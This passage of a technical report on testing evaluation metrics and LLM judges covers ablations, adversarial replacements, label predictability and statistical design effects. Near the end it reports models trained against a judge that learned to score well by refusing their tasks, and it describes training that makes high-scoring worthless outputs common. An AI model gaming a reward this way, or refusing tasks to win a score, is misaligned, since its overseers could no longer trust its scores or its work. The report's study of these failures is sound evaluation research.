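where the sum covers every set S that excludes i. Each fact-checker adds 60 detections if it joins first and none if it joins second, so each gets a value of 30. The values always add up to the difference between the full metric's performance and the performance with no components at all.

*Circe* (2026) provides enough figures to try this on a real metric. The metric combines three signals, abbreviated CIC, RG and LC, to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%. The full metric averages 71.76%, 21.76 points above guessing. The Shapley values in the table are calculated from the average AUROCs for single signals, pairs and the full metric.

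| Signal | Points above guessing when used alone | Points lost when removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC | 15.90 | 2.05 | 8.05 |
| RG | 16.16 | 2.55 | 8.43 |
| LC | 9.52 | 2.89 | 5.28 |

LC is the weakest signal alone, but removing it causes the largest loss, probably because CIC and RG share more information with each other than with LC. The three losses add up to only 7.49 points, about a third of the metric's advantage over guessing. Most of the advantage comes from information that at least two signals carry, and removing one signal at a time does not measure the contribution of this shared information.

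The 2.89 points lost is the relevant number for deciding whether to drop LC. The Shapley value is better for judging how much the metric relies on each kind of evidence, but it doesn't reveal redundancy by itself. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that two identical models each receive positive Shapley credit, even though either could be removed without any loss. Comparing the Shapley value with the loss from removal is more informative. *ModelLens* (2026), a system that predicts which model will do best on a task, made this comparison for its inputs and found that a model's name and its description were each useful alone but added much less when combined.

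Shapley values require a result for every combination of components, so three components need 8 versions of the metric and ten need 1,024. This takes little computation if the composite only averages sub-scores that the tester has already stored, but more if removing a component changes the input to the others. For example, *SMILE* (2025), a metric for answers to questions, combines a score for similar meaning with a score for matching keywords. Before scoring, a small language model expands very short reference answers to nearer the length of the outputs. Removing that step means recalculating the similarity scores.

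Some LLM judges can also be ablated using only their stored answers. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) studies judges that answer a list of yes-or-no checks and pass an output only if every answer is yes. If an output fails four checks, it will still fail if you remove any one of them, so each check looks unnecessary. The Shapley value gives each failed check a quarter of the credit for the verdict, or 1/k when k checks fail.

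This shortcut assumes that the judge's answer to one check doesn't depend on the rest of the list. That seems roughly true, since lengthening or shortening the list changed 2.1% to 3.5% of answers, while rerunning the same list changed up to 3.2%. A check that gets no credit may still be useful, because the test set may contain no output that fails it. The fluency score in the worked example had the same problem.

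### Withholding the source document

An LLM judge that returns a single verdict has no sub-scores to drop, but a tester can still withhold part of its input. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who all work for the company Hosho, tested three judges on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports each claim. They ran each judge on every claim with and without the document, and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

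The judges were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items that a judge flags and the share of sound items that it does not flag. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, and the document helped on all 11 datasets. The most expensive judge costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document the best and worst judges were only 0.022 apart.

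As expected, judges do badly when they can't see the source document. Removing it is still a useful test, because a judge that did equally well without it would have to be grading something other than support. This nearly happened on long-document summaries from another dataset, HaluEval, where including the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. A developer who assumed that the judge was checking those summaries against their sources would be mostly wrong.

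Removing the source can make a judge flag too many sentences rather than overlook errors. On news summaries from the FRANK dataset, the judge flagged 93% of the faulty sentences without seeing the article, but it also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences and slightly fewer of the faulty ones. A tester who used only target edits would have concluded that the article made the judge worse.

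#### The wrong document

Adding a document gives the judge evidence but also makes the prompt longer. Kumar and colleagues separated these effects by using a control document, the source of a different item of the same type and length. They tested this control on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers in which people had marked the errors.

| What the judge saw | Share of marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
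|---|---|---|
| No source | 0.607 | 12.4 |
| Another item's source | 0.761 | 20.9 |
| The correct source | 0.923 | 7.5 |

The judge found more errors when given the wrong document, but only because it made more complaints overall. Kumar and colleagues had predicted that the share of errors found would barely change. That share is also less reliable than the false-alarm figure, because a language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. In a larger comparison of judges with and without the correct source, a stricter matching rule based on quoted text removed the source's advantage (92% with the source, 95% without). False alarms are easier to count, since any complaint about an error-free answer is false.

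#### References that help and references that harm

Many evaluation pipelines store a reference answer for each question, and giving the judge this answer is cheaper than giving it a long source. Whether this works depends on how many good answers the task allows. The table shows balanced accuracy for FRANK, where an article has many acceptable summaries, and for HaluEval questions that have one correct answer.

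| Extra material | News summaries | Questions with one answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For the summaries, the reference was useless alone and harmful when added to the article, where it raised false alarms from 31% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues think the judge marked true sentences as unsupported when the reference summary left those facts out. For the questions, the reference worked better than the source. Part of this advantage is trivial, because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to recognise. But the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%).

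Removing only the reference from the full prompt would lead to opposite recommendations for these two tasks. Each result also comes from one dataset and one judge, though it was consistent across the three runs by Kumar and colleagues.

#### Predictions that failed

Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before the relevant runs. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the thresholds they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from cybernetics, the theory of control systems, failed.

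Shapley values can mislead, as an experiment by Kumar and colleagues shows. They tested every combination of four choices on 166 answers: whether the judge was given the question, the source and a list of what counts as an error, and whether it was an LLM or a program built on an entailment model. The choice of judge contributed 0.181 to the share of errors found and the source contributed 0.105, although they had expected the source to contribute most. But without the source, the program labeled every claim unsupported, so it caught every error but also raised 9.45 false alarms per error-free answer. In the LLM judge's results alone, the source contributed 0.322. This figure is more sensible, but Kumar and colleagues chose this analysis after the planned one had failed.

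They also predicted that the judge would do worse without the question, but on HaluEval its balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790. With the question, it flagged 54% of the correct answers, compared with 20% when given only the answer. The judge may have generated its own answer and marked any difference from it as an error, but the two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain.

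The predictions were in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers can't confirm when they were written. Still, Kumar and colleagues list every failed prediction, which makes the successful ones more credible. One successful prediction was the gain on LLM-AggreFact from including the document, and measuring that gain doesn't require a model to match complaints to errors.

### Agreement among judges is not accuracy

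Some ablations measure how well judges agree with one another instead of how often they are right. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and three LLM judges graded 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. All six received the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's answer. The researchers then withheld either the regulation or the model answer from the LLM judges. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

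| Graders and materials | Alpha |
|---|---|
| LLM judges, all materials | 0.77 |
| LLM judges, no regulation | 0.57 |
| LLM judges, no model answer | 0.47 |
| Examiners, all materials | 0.36 |

The judges' scores clearly depended on both documents, but 15 answers are too few to estimate how strongly. The 95% interval for the 0.77 runs from 0.54 to 0.91.

Three judges who compare every essay with the same model answer will tend to agree, and they would probably also agree if that answer contained a mistake. So these figures don't show that the model answer made the judges more accurate, and the judges' higher alpha doesn't mean that they graded better than the examiners.

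Most of the examiners' disagreement came from three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 out of 10. The other two gave them 6 to 8, and the judges gave them 5.5 to 7. The regulation doesn't settle which reading is correct, and if the strict examiner is right, all three judges scored these answers too high. Without these answers, alpha is 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges.

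Akarajaradwong and colleagues later extended the panel to 26 LLM judges, and none consistently graded the disputed answers as the strict examiner did. Adding more judges therefore wouldn't have exposed the problem. To learn whether seeing the model answer makes judges more accurate, a tester would have to decide beforehand what counts as correct on disputed answers, then compare the judges' scores with and without the model answer against trusted scores.

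### Deleting part of the output

Deleting a required passage tests whether a metric responds to missing content. If a criterion requires a medical answer to mention a drug's main side effect, removing the sentence that mentions it should lower the score. A matching control removes a sentence of similar length that the criterion doesn't require. Without this control, a drop in the score may only mean that the metric gives longer answers higher scores.

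*Super Research* (2026), a study of long research reports written by language models, shows why the control matters. It took 120 reports and either removed one to three key facts or added one to three relevant ones. Scores from the study's own graph-based metric moved in the right direction in 57.4% to 79.6% of cases, depending on the quality being scored and the type of edit. Scores from an LLM judge did so in only 14.8% to 22.2%.

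The judge's poor result could mean that its score usually stayed the same, which might only reflect a coarse scale, or that it often moved the wrong way. The graph metric's result is also hard to interpret, because removing facts shortens a report and adding them lengthens it. A metric that only counted words would therefore move in the right direction every time, but it would fail a control that added or removed irrelevant sentences.

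### Predicting verdicts without the output

The most extreme input ablation, which researchers call a partial-input test, withholds the entire output from the judge. A judge's verdict should depend on the output, so if the rest of the prompt is enough to predict the verdict, the tester needs to find out why.

Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier to predict an LLM judge's pass-or-fail verdicts from the HealthBench criterion alone. The judge was the same small Qwen model as in their reversal experiments. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which of four models had written the answers, whereas always guessing the more common verdict would give 0.50. Criteria that the judge marked as failed tended to be longer and to contain words like "fail" and "not".

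The exact figures are doubtful. Bagaria and colleagues report five measures for each of the four models, once from cross-validation and once from a separate test set. All 20 pairs are identical to three decimal places, which would be very unlikely if the two sets of results were separate. The broader finding is more secure, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies also did better than always guessing the most common verdict.

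#### Some criteria are harder to meet

A perfect judge's verdicts could be just as predictable. Naming the correct starting dose of a particular drug is harder than advising a patient to see a doctor, so weak models will fail the first criterion more often. Suppose models meet half the criteria 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A classifier that predicts a pass for every easy criterion and a fail for every hard one would predict a perfect judge's verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 0.90, which is higher than any result Bagaria and colleagues report.

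They recognise this explanation and offer their reversal experiments as evidence against it. Those experiments show that the judge often failed to change its verdict when it should have, but not that the criterion's wording was the reason. They also argue that the effect is unlikely to come from the dataset alone because the classifier never sees the answer. But the classifier can infer difficulty from the criterion, so this doesn't rule out difficulty as an explanation.

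A better test would use only answers that human graders have already marked as meeting their criterion, and check whether the criterion's text still predicts which ones the judge fails. If it does, the text is predicting the judge's mistakes. Differences in how often models meet a criterion can't explain the result, because every answer in the sample meets its criterion.

### Labels that surface features can predict

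Partial-input tests can also expose a weakness in the labels that researchers use to validate judges. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on pairs of answers to predict which one the dataset labels as better. The predictors could use features such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedges, but not the meaning of the text. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

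| Dataset | Source of the labels | Pairs | Labels predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | how the pair was built | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | how the pair was built | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | how the pair was built | 3,981 | 54.7% |
| MT-Bench | human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |

The range of 55% to 67% comes from these four datasets, although Chen and colleagues describe it as covering five public datasets. The fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of individual answers and has no pairs to compare.

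Controlling for one surface feature can introduce the opposite bias. RewardBench tried to stop judges from succeeding just by preferring longer answers. As a result, a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of its pairs. The better answer in RM-Bench is harder to predict from style, because the benchmark includes each answer in three styles and compares them in every combination.

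The problem was far worse in a dataset that some of the same researchers had built earlier. Each label in it depended on how the answer had been generated, and surface features predicted 99.6% of the labels.

Chen and colleagues also claim that the public datasets look sound when a predictor sees one answer at a time and much weaker when it sees pairs. Most of this difference comes from switching statistics. For MT-Bench, they compare a chance-corrected agreement of 0.30 for single answers with a raw accuracy of 67.4% for pairs. Chance-corrected agreement for pairs is 0.35, only slightly higher than for single answers. For RewardBench, it is 0.30 for single answers and 0.25 for pairs.

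#### What this means for validation

A judge that agrees with 70% of MT-Bench's votes does little better than a predictor that ignores meaning. Chen and colleagues propose that researchers report validation power, which is people's agreement with the votes minus the best surface predictor's, both corrected for chance. If people agreed with the votes at a kappa of 0.60, MT-Bench's validation power would be 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25. The smaller the validation power, the less a judge's agreement with the votes shows about whether the judge measures the construct.

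The surface predictors' score is useful, but it can make a dataset look worse than it is, because the predictors learned from that dataset's own labels and a general-purpose LLM judge usually hasn't. When Chen and colleagues trained a predictor on one dataset and tested it on another, its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.16 and 0.11 in the two cases where the labels were compatible. A judge that hasn't been trained on such labels could therefore exploit only a small part of these patterns, such as a general preference for longer answers. A scorer trained on similar data could exploit more.

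Predictable labels can also be correct. People may prefer a longer answer because it contains more useful information. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether MT-Bench's voters preferred length itself or something that tends to come with it.

Researchers can learn more from the same labels by measuring a judge's accuracy separately on the pairs that the surface predictor gets right and the pairs it gets wrong. For example, a judge that agrees with 80% of MT-Bench's votes could be right on 95% of the pairs where the surface features point to the preferred answer but only 50% of the pairs where they mislead, which is no better than chance.

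## Replacing good outputs with worthless ones

An adversarial replacement swaps a good output for a worthless one that keeps only surface features, such as fluency, length, topic or format. If the score stays high, it must come from something the replacement kept, so the tester learns what the metric rewards. A small edit, by contrast, leaves most of the good output in place, so a judge that lowers its score only slightly may be right.

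### A ladder of replacements

Suppose the question is why a town council rejected a plan for a bridge, and the source is a record of the debate. The table lists five worthless replacements for a good answer, roughly in order of how hard they are to recognise.

| Replacement | What it keeps | Shortcut that a high score reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Empty text | nothing | a default score for missing output |
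| The good answer with its words shuffled | vocabulary, length, topic | matching words without reading them in order |
| An answer about another town's school budget | fluency, format, usual length | rewarding good writing |
| An answer about when the council voted | all of these, plus the topic and facts from the source | rewarding the right topic or true statements |
| A promise to explain the rejection, with no explanation | the wording of the request, a helpful tone | rewarding willingness to answer |

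The two easiest replacements, an empty translation and an unrelated one, also show how low a metric's scores go. Karpinska and colleagues use them for this because learned translation metrics often have no fixed minimum. Most metrics reject empty text, so the researchers use a single full stop instead. The score from COMET-QE, a learned metric that compares a translation with its source, changed more when words were misspelled than when the whole translation was replaced with an unrelated one.

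A metric can reject a replacement that is easy to detect and still accept one that is harder to detect. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system that scores students' short answers about how they would handle difficult situations, such as a quarrel between the leaders of a group project. A language model picks out features of the answer, and a regression formula turns them into a score from 1 to 5. They paired 545 real answers with the wrong questions.

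| Answer paired with | Average score | Share with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Its own question | 3.11 | 3.7% |
| Another question about the same skill | 2.38 | 13.2% |
| A question about a different skill | 1.69 | 35.0% |

When Walsh and Ivan instead kept each answer with its own question and randomly changed each character with 50% probability, the average was 1.70. The system therefore scored a fluent answer about the wrong skill much like unreadable text, but gave higher scores when the skill matched.

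Walsh and Ivan, who work for the company that runs the test, conclude that the system penalises off-topic answers heavily. This is less clear when the off-topic answer is about the same skill as the question. Some of the leniency may be justified, because a good answer about teamwork shows some understanding of teamwork whatever the question was. But the sample also included many weak answers, whose scores could not fall far, so the averages probably understate how much a good answer's score drops.

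### Minutes from the wrong meeting

AutoMin is a competition for systems that write meeting minutes. While preparing the 2025 results, the organisers noticed that some of GPT-4's minutes from 2023 had been attached by mistake to the wrong sessions of the European Parliament. In *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge*, Shinde, Besacier and colleagues (2025) checked 91 meetings by hand and found 45 with the wrong minutes. To test the scoring, they compared the scores of these minutes with those of correctly matched ones.

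| Score | Correct minutes | Wrong minutes |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, relevance (1–5) | 4.68 | 1.24 |
| LLM judge, adequacy (1–5) | 4.61 | 1.20 |
| LLM judge, fluency (1–5) | 4.93 | 4.64 |
| LLM judge, grammar (1–5) | 4.98 | 4.82 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.26 | 0.12 |

Of the 13 scores examined, 11 were significantly lower for minutes of the wrong meeting. The two exceptions were grammar scores from two versions of the judge's prompt, which should not have fallen because such minutes can still be grammatical. Fluency should not have fallen either, but it did, and the drop was larger with a simpler prompt, from 4.64 to 3.99. This suggests that the judge's fluency scores partly reflected the content. Some of the difference may come from the sample, since the correct group also includes minutes that GPT-4 wrote in 2025.

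A metric can show a significant difference between averages and still fail to identify individual mismatches. The wrong minutes' average ROUGE-1 score was more than half that of the correct minutes, probably because parliamentary sessions share a lot of vocabulary. The standard deviations were 0.13 for correct minutes and 0.06 for wrong ones, so many scores in the two groups must overlap.

Passing this test is also weak evidence that a judge can make harder judgements. On a different set of meetings, the same judge's scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.17 for adequacy and 0.13 for relevance. A judge can easily notice that minutes describe another meeting and still be poor at deciding which of two relevant summaries is better.

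### Answers to a different question

Šindelář and Bojar (2025) tested LLM judges in a competition, described in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*. The judges scored answers from 0 to 100, given a source text and a question. To make worthless answers, Šindelář and Bojar replaced an answer with one to a different question, from the same section of the source where possible. They also altered the questions, shuffled the words of answers and swapped in unrelated sources.

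The paper's text and table captions conflict over which of two sets of results is for the swapped answers and which is for the altered questions, so the table in this report gives both figures.

| Judge | Original answers | Answers to other questions | Shuffled answers or unrelated sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 82.9 | 59.4 or 67.4 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.5 | 57.7 or 58.8 | 55.4 |
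| GPT-4.1-nano | 65.5 | 26.4 or 49.4 | 13.3 |

Whichever figures are correct, all three judges scored the fluent answers far too highly, given that these almost never addressed the question. All three also scored them higher than the group with shuffled answers and unrelated sources. Šindelář and Bojar think the judges rate an answer as correct when it is only similar in meaning to the source or question.

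Mistral-7B gave the worthless answers an average score of 57.7, with a standard deviation of 49.4. On a scale from 0 to 100, that is the largest standard deviation possible with that average, √(57.7 × 42.3), and it occurs only when every score is 0 or 100. Mistral-7B must therefore have given full marks to about 58% of the worthless answers, compared with about 62% of the originals.

The true drop should be smaller than the full 100 points, because many of the original answers were bad too. In a small manual check, the three systems that wrote them averaged only 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 for correctness. An answering system may also notice that the source doesn't cover an altered question, and it deserves a high score if it says so. The judges were small models, and only two teams submitted one, so stronger judges may do much better.

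With scores sorted into three bands, pairs of judges agreed on 43% to 65% of swapped answers, compared with 68% to 82% of ordinary ones. Šindelář and Bojar suggest using disagreement as a warning sign, but it isn't reliable, because two of the three pairs agreed slightly more than usual when the words of the question had been shuffled.

### Promises without content

A harmfulness metric is meant to measure harm, so the "good" output in this test is a harmful one. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as harmful only if it is unsafe, addresses the request and gives real help with it. It pairs each harmful request with four harmful responses and eight harmless ones: three refusals or warnings, three responses to unrelated requests, one repetition of the request and one response that agrees to help but provides nothing.

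The study tested four published judge prompts, all with GPT-4o. With a prompt from JailbreakBench, the judge gave the empty affirmations an average score of 0.961 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt explicitly tells it to treat them as safe. With another prompt, which the study calls Fine-tuning Eval, the judge always gave them the maximum score.

The next table shows how often each metric ranked the outputs correctly. For each request, the harmless output is compared with the lowest-scoring of the four harmful responses. The metric gets 1 if the harmless output scored lower and 0 if it scored higher. A tie gets 0.5, except for refusals, where it gets 0.

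| Metric | Refusal | Unrelated response | Repeated request | Empty affirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench prompt | 0.984 | 0.793 | 0.779 | 0.506 |
| PAIR prompt | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.928 | 0.086 |
| Fine-tuning Eval prompt | 0.993 | 0.430 | 0.321 | 0.128 |
| StrongReject prompt | 0.945 | 0.864 | 0.965 | 0.632 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.945 | 0.976 |

The PAIR prompt handled refusals and repeated requests well but failed almost completely on empty affirmations, so a tester who tried only the other replacements would have missed its main weakness. Random scores without ties would give 0.2 in the last column, because the affirmation would rank below all four harmful responses one time in five. Two of the prompts did worse. The column for unrelated responses is harder, since the metric has to rank all three below all four harmful ones, which would happen one time in 35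 with random scores.

ROUGE-1 did best on affirmations because they are short, not because it detects harm. ROUGE-1 recall is the share of a reference answer's words that also appear in the output, so a one-sentence promise scores low against a long reference. On unrelated responses, which are full-length, ROUGE-1 did worse than two of the LLM judges. A long, useless response that uses many of the reference's words might score well.

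Better instructions helped only a little. Yang, Zheng and colleagues wrote a prompt that requires useful information not already in the request, and its score for affirmations was 0.679. They then trained a small model on 300 examples, 200 of them labelled using ROUGE-1, and it scored 0.967.

### Scoring the check

The simplest result is the average drop from the original to the replacement. To compare metrics with different scales, a tester can calculate how much of the score survives. If x is the original, r the replacement and f₀ the lowest score the metric gives, the share kept is

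K = (f(r) − f₀) / (f(x) − f₀)

For metrics without a fixed minimum, the score for empty text can serve as f₀. Calculated from average scores, K is 7% for the relevance of AutoMin's wrong minutes. In Walsh and Ivan's test, K is 33% for answers about a different skill and 65% for answers about the same skill. For ELOQUENT's unrelated answers, K ranges from 40% to 94%, depending on the judge and on which published figure is right.

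Testers should also report the share of replacements that score above the pass mark. With a pass mark of 6 out of 10, an average of 4 could mean that no worthless answer passes or that 40% of them pass with full marks.

Neither number accounts for the actual change in quality. The original may be mediocre, and an answer to a different question may contain part of what the user wanted. The deviation s that Sai and colleagues use for small edits does account for this, but if a judge overrates both texts equally, the error cancels out. Suppose people give the original 0.7 and the replacement 0.1, and a judge gives them 0.9 and 0.6. The judge's score falls by 0.3 and people's by 0.6, so s is −0.3, although the judge overrates the replacement by 0.5. The tester should therefore also report the judge's score for the replacement minus people's score for it.

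As with small edits, the test needs a control to identify metrics that are merely strict. The control should be another good output, such as a different correct answer to the same question. The four harmful responses in HarmMetric Eval serve as this control. They revealed a second fault in Fine-tuning Eval, which gave an average of 4.66 out of 5 to repeated requests but only 4.01 to one group of harmful responses that began with a refusal and then complied.

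A metric should give a replacement a low score only if the replacement lacks the construct it is meant to measure. An empty promise, for example, contains no false statements, so a metric that only counts false statements should give it a perfect score. That score would be a reason to add a measure of completeness, but it wouldn't be evidence that the metric miscounts false statements.

### What a worst case says about ordinary use

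One argument against taking these failures too seriously is that working systems rarely produce such outputs. Two classifiers in HarmMetric Eval support this argument. For a classifier that answers only yes or no, the ranking score for empty affirmations is ½ + ½(a − q), where a is the share of requests for which the classifier flagged all four harmful responses and q is the share of affirmations it flagged. If neither classifier flagged any refusals, the published scores imply that the classifier from HarmBench, another safety benchmark, flagged about 98% of the affirmations, while the small model that Yang, Zheng and colleagues trained flagged almost none. Yet the two agreed with human labels almost equally often on a set of labelled responses (82.5% and 82.9%).

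The same figures support the opposite view. Someone who looked only at agreement with people would think the two classifiers were interchangeable, and would discover the difference only when a model began to produce empty affirmations, which some models often do, according to Yang, Zheng and colleagues. Faulty software also produces worthless outputs, as in AutoMin's mix-up. One of ELOQUENT's entrants submitted quizzes with many questions about a completely different part of the text.

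A shortcut may also distort the scores of ordinary outputs. A judge that gives 60 points to an answer that is on topic but doesn't address the question probably gives too many to one that partly addresses it, which would make good and mediocre systems look closer than they are. Replacement tests give some evidence of this distortion, but measuring it takes matched pairs with smaller differences.

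The effect of a known failure depends mostly on how often it occurs. If a share ε of a system's outputs are worthless and the metric scores each one g too high, the system's average is too high by εg. With g = 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error is 0.006 if 1% of outputs are worthless, which is too small to affect most comparisons. If 20% are worthless, the error is 0.12, which is enough to put a worse system ahead.

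### When systems are trained against the metric

When developers use a metric as the training signal, the model becomes more likely to produce whatever scores well. If a worthless output scores as well as a good one and is easier to produce, training can turn it from very rare to very common. The metric's accuracy measured before training is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the trained model's outputs.

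Even choosing the highest-scoring of several outputs increases the risk of picking a worthless one. If 1% of a model's outputs are worthless but get the top score, the chance that at least one appears among 100 samples is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. But *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that ordinary accuracy was a good guide to how well reward models choose among several outputs, so such failures may be uncommon in practice. It also concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for training.

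*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) suggests that a reward model's lower-bound performance may better predict its results in training, which is a reason to take worst cases seriously when evaluating reward models.

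In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, then trained other models to score well with the small judges. On a fixed test set, one small judge agreed with the larger judge at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 and another at 0.86, but these figures did not predict how models trained against each judge would turn out. Models trained against the first eventually scored badly with the larger judge. A Llama model trained against the second scored very well with the larger judge, but did so by refusing the tasks it was given. It also beat a baseline about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which used a different LLM judge.

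Researchers have also searched for inputs that inflate scores, and Usami and colleagues cite work in which such inputs reached high win rates without being correspondingly good.

A fixed set of replacements can't cover everything a model will learn to produce. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training, a reward model scores only the current model's outputs, so accuracy measured on other outputs may be misleading. A team that trains against a metric should therefore have people regularly read some of the highest-scoring outputs and add any worthless ones to the test set.

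## Why many edits of one case are not many cases

Most checks of a metric produce an average, such as the mean drop in score after an edit or the share of errors that a judge catches. The precision of that average depends on how many independent observations went into it. A tester who makes six edited versions of each of 40 cases has 240 matched pairs but only 40 cases.

Texts made from the same case tend to get similar scores. This makes the comparison within a pair more precise, because subtracting one score from the other removes whatever the two versions share. But several pairs from one case add less precision than the same number of pairs from different cases, because the later pairs partly repeat the first.

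### What pairing gains

The variance of the difference between two scores is

var(f(x) − f(x′)) = var(f(x)) + var(f(x′)) − 2 cov(f(x), f(x′))

Suppose a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2 for both originals and edited versions. If the tester compares originals with edited versions of other texts, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference in scores is 4 + 4 = 8. If the tester compares two versions of the same text and their scores correlate at 0.9, the covariance is 3.6 and the variance is 4 + 4 − 2 × 3.6 = 0.8. Forty pairs then give an average difference as precise as 400 originals and 400 unrelated edited texts would.

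Comparing two models on the same questions brings a similar benefit, because both models tend to find the same questions hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing for this reason. In a worked example, he says that a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a third, but his formula gives a half. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that across 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, the usual unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Two versions of one text are usually more alike than two models' answers, so the gain from matched pairs should be larger.

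A tester has to compute the standard error from the differences between the originals and their edited versions. Computing a separate standard error for each group and combining them as if the texts were unrelated loses the precision gained from pairing.

### What repeated edits lose

The differences can also be alike within a case. A judge might miss every error in a long technical answer and catch every error in a short one. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this likeness:

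ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

σ_b² is the variance of the typical difference across cases, and σ_w² is the variance of the differences within one case. When the ICC is 0, the differences from two edits of one case are no more alike than those from edits of two different cases, and when it is 1, all edits of a case give the same difference, so edits after the first add no information.

Let σ² be the total variance of the differences. The sum of m differences from one case contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ICC × σ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

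(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates the variance. Dividing the number of pairs by the design effect gives the effective number of pairs.

The ICC has to be calculated from the differences, as in Kotawala's analysis, not from the raw scores. Raw scores may be similar within a case just because the original was good, and subtraction removes that effect.

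Subtraction also introduces a new correlation between score differences from the same case, because they all share the same original. Suppose every edit truly lowers the score by the same amount, and each text's score has an independent error with variance v. Each difference then has a variance of 2v, and any two differences from one case have a covariance of v because they share the original's error. Their ICC is therefore 0.5, even though the true effect is the same in every case. Comparing each target edit with its own harmless paraphrase, instead of with the shared original, removes this correlation.

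### Forty cases with six edits each

Suppose 40 cases with six edits each show a mean drop of 0.10. The 240 differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 and an ICC of 0.4. A tester who treats the pairs as independent gets a standard error of 0.6/√240 = 0.039 and a 95% interval of 0.024 to 0.176. That interval excludes zero, so the tester would report that the metric responds to the edits.

The design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3, so the effective number of pairs is 240/3 = 80. The standard error becomes 0.6/√80 = 0.067, and the interval runs from −0.031 to 0.231. Because the interval includes zero, these results are compatible with a metric that doesn't respond at all.

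An easy way to get the correct standard error is to average the six differences in each case and treat the 40 averages as the data. Their standard deviation is about 0.42, so the standard error is 0.42/√40, again about 0.067.

To estimate the ICC when every case has m edits, a tester needs two quantities. MSB is m times the variance of the case averages, and MSW is the average variance within a case. Then

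ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (m − 1) × MSW)

In the example, MSB is 1.08 and MSW is 0.216, which gives 0.864/2.16 = 0.4.

Mixing unlike groups distorts this estimate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) studies models that judge the same response many times and computes the design effect separately for correct and incorrect responses. A perfect judge accepts every correct response and rejects every incorrect one, so if the two groups were pooled, its repeated verdicts would look highly correlated only because it is accurate.

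### More edits or more cases

Adding edits to each case soon helps very little. As the number of edits per case (m) grows, the effective number of pairs approaches the number of cases divided by the ICC, which is 40/0.4 = 100 in the example. The table uses the same mean, standard deviation and ICC.

| Cases | Edits per case | Effective pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | −0.086 to 0.286 |
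| 40 | 6 | 80 | −0.031 to 0.231 |
| 40 | unlimited | 100 | −0.018 to 0.218 |
| 80 | 3 | 133 | −0.002 to 0.202 |
| 240 | 1 | 240 | 0.024 to 0.176 |

New cases usually cost more than new edits, though. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, work out how many times to run a model on each programming problem, given the price of a run and of a new problem. Applied to edits, their formula for the best number per case is

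m\* = √[ (1 − ICC)/ICC × (cost of a case / cost of an edit) ]

With an ICC of 0.4, six edits per case is best if a new case costs 24 times as much as an edit. If it costs only four times as much, two or three edits are enough.

Even a modest ICC matters when each case has many observations. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The ICC was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

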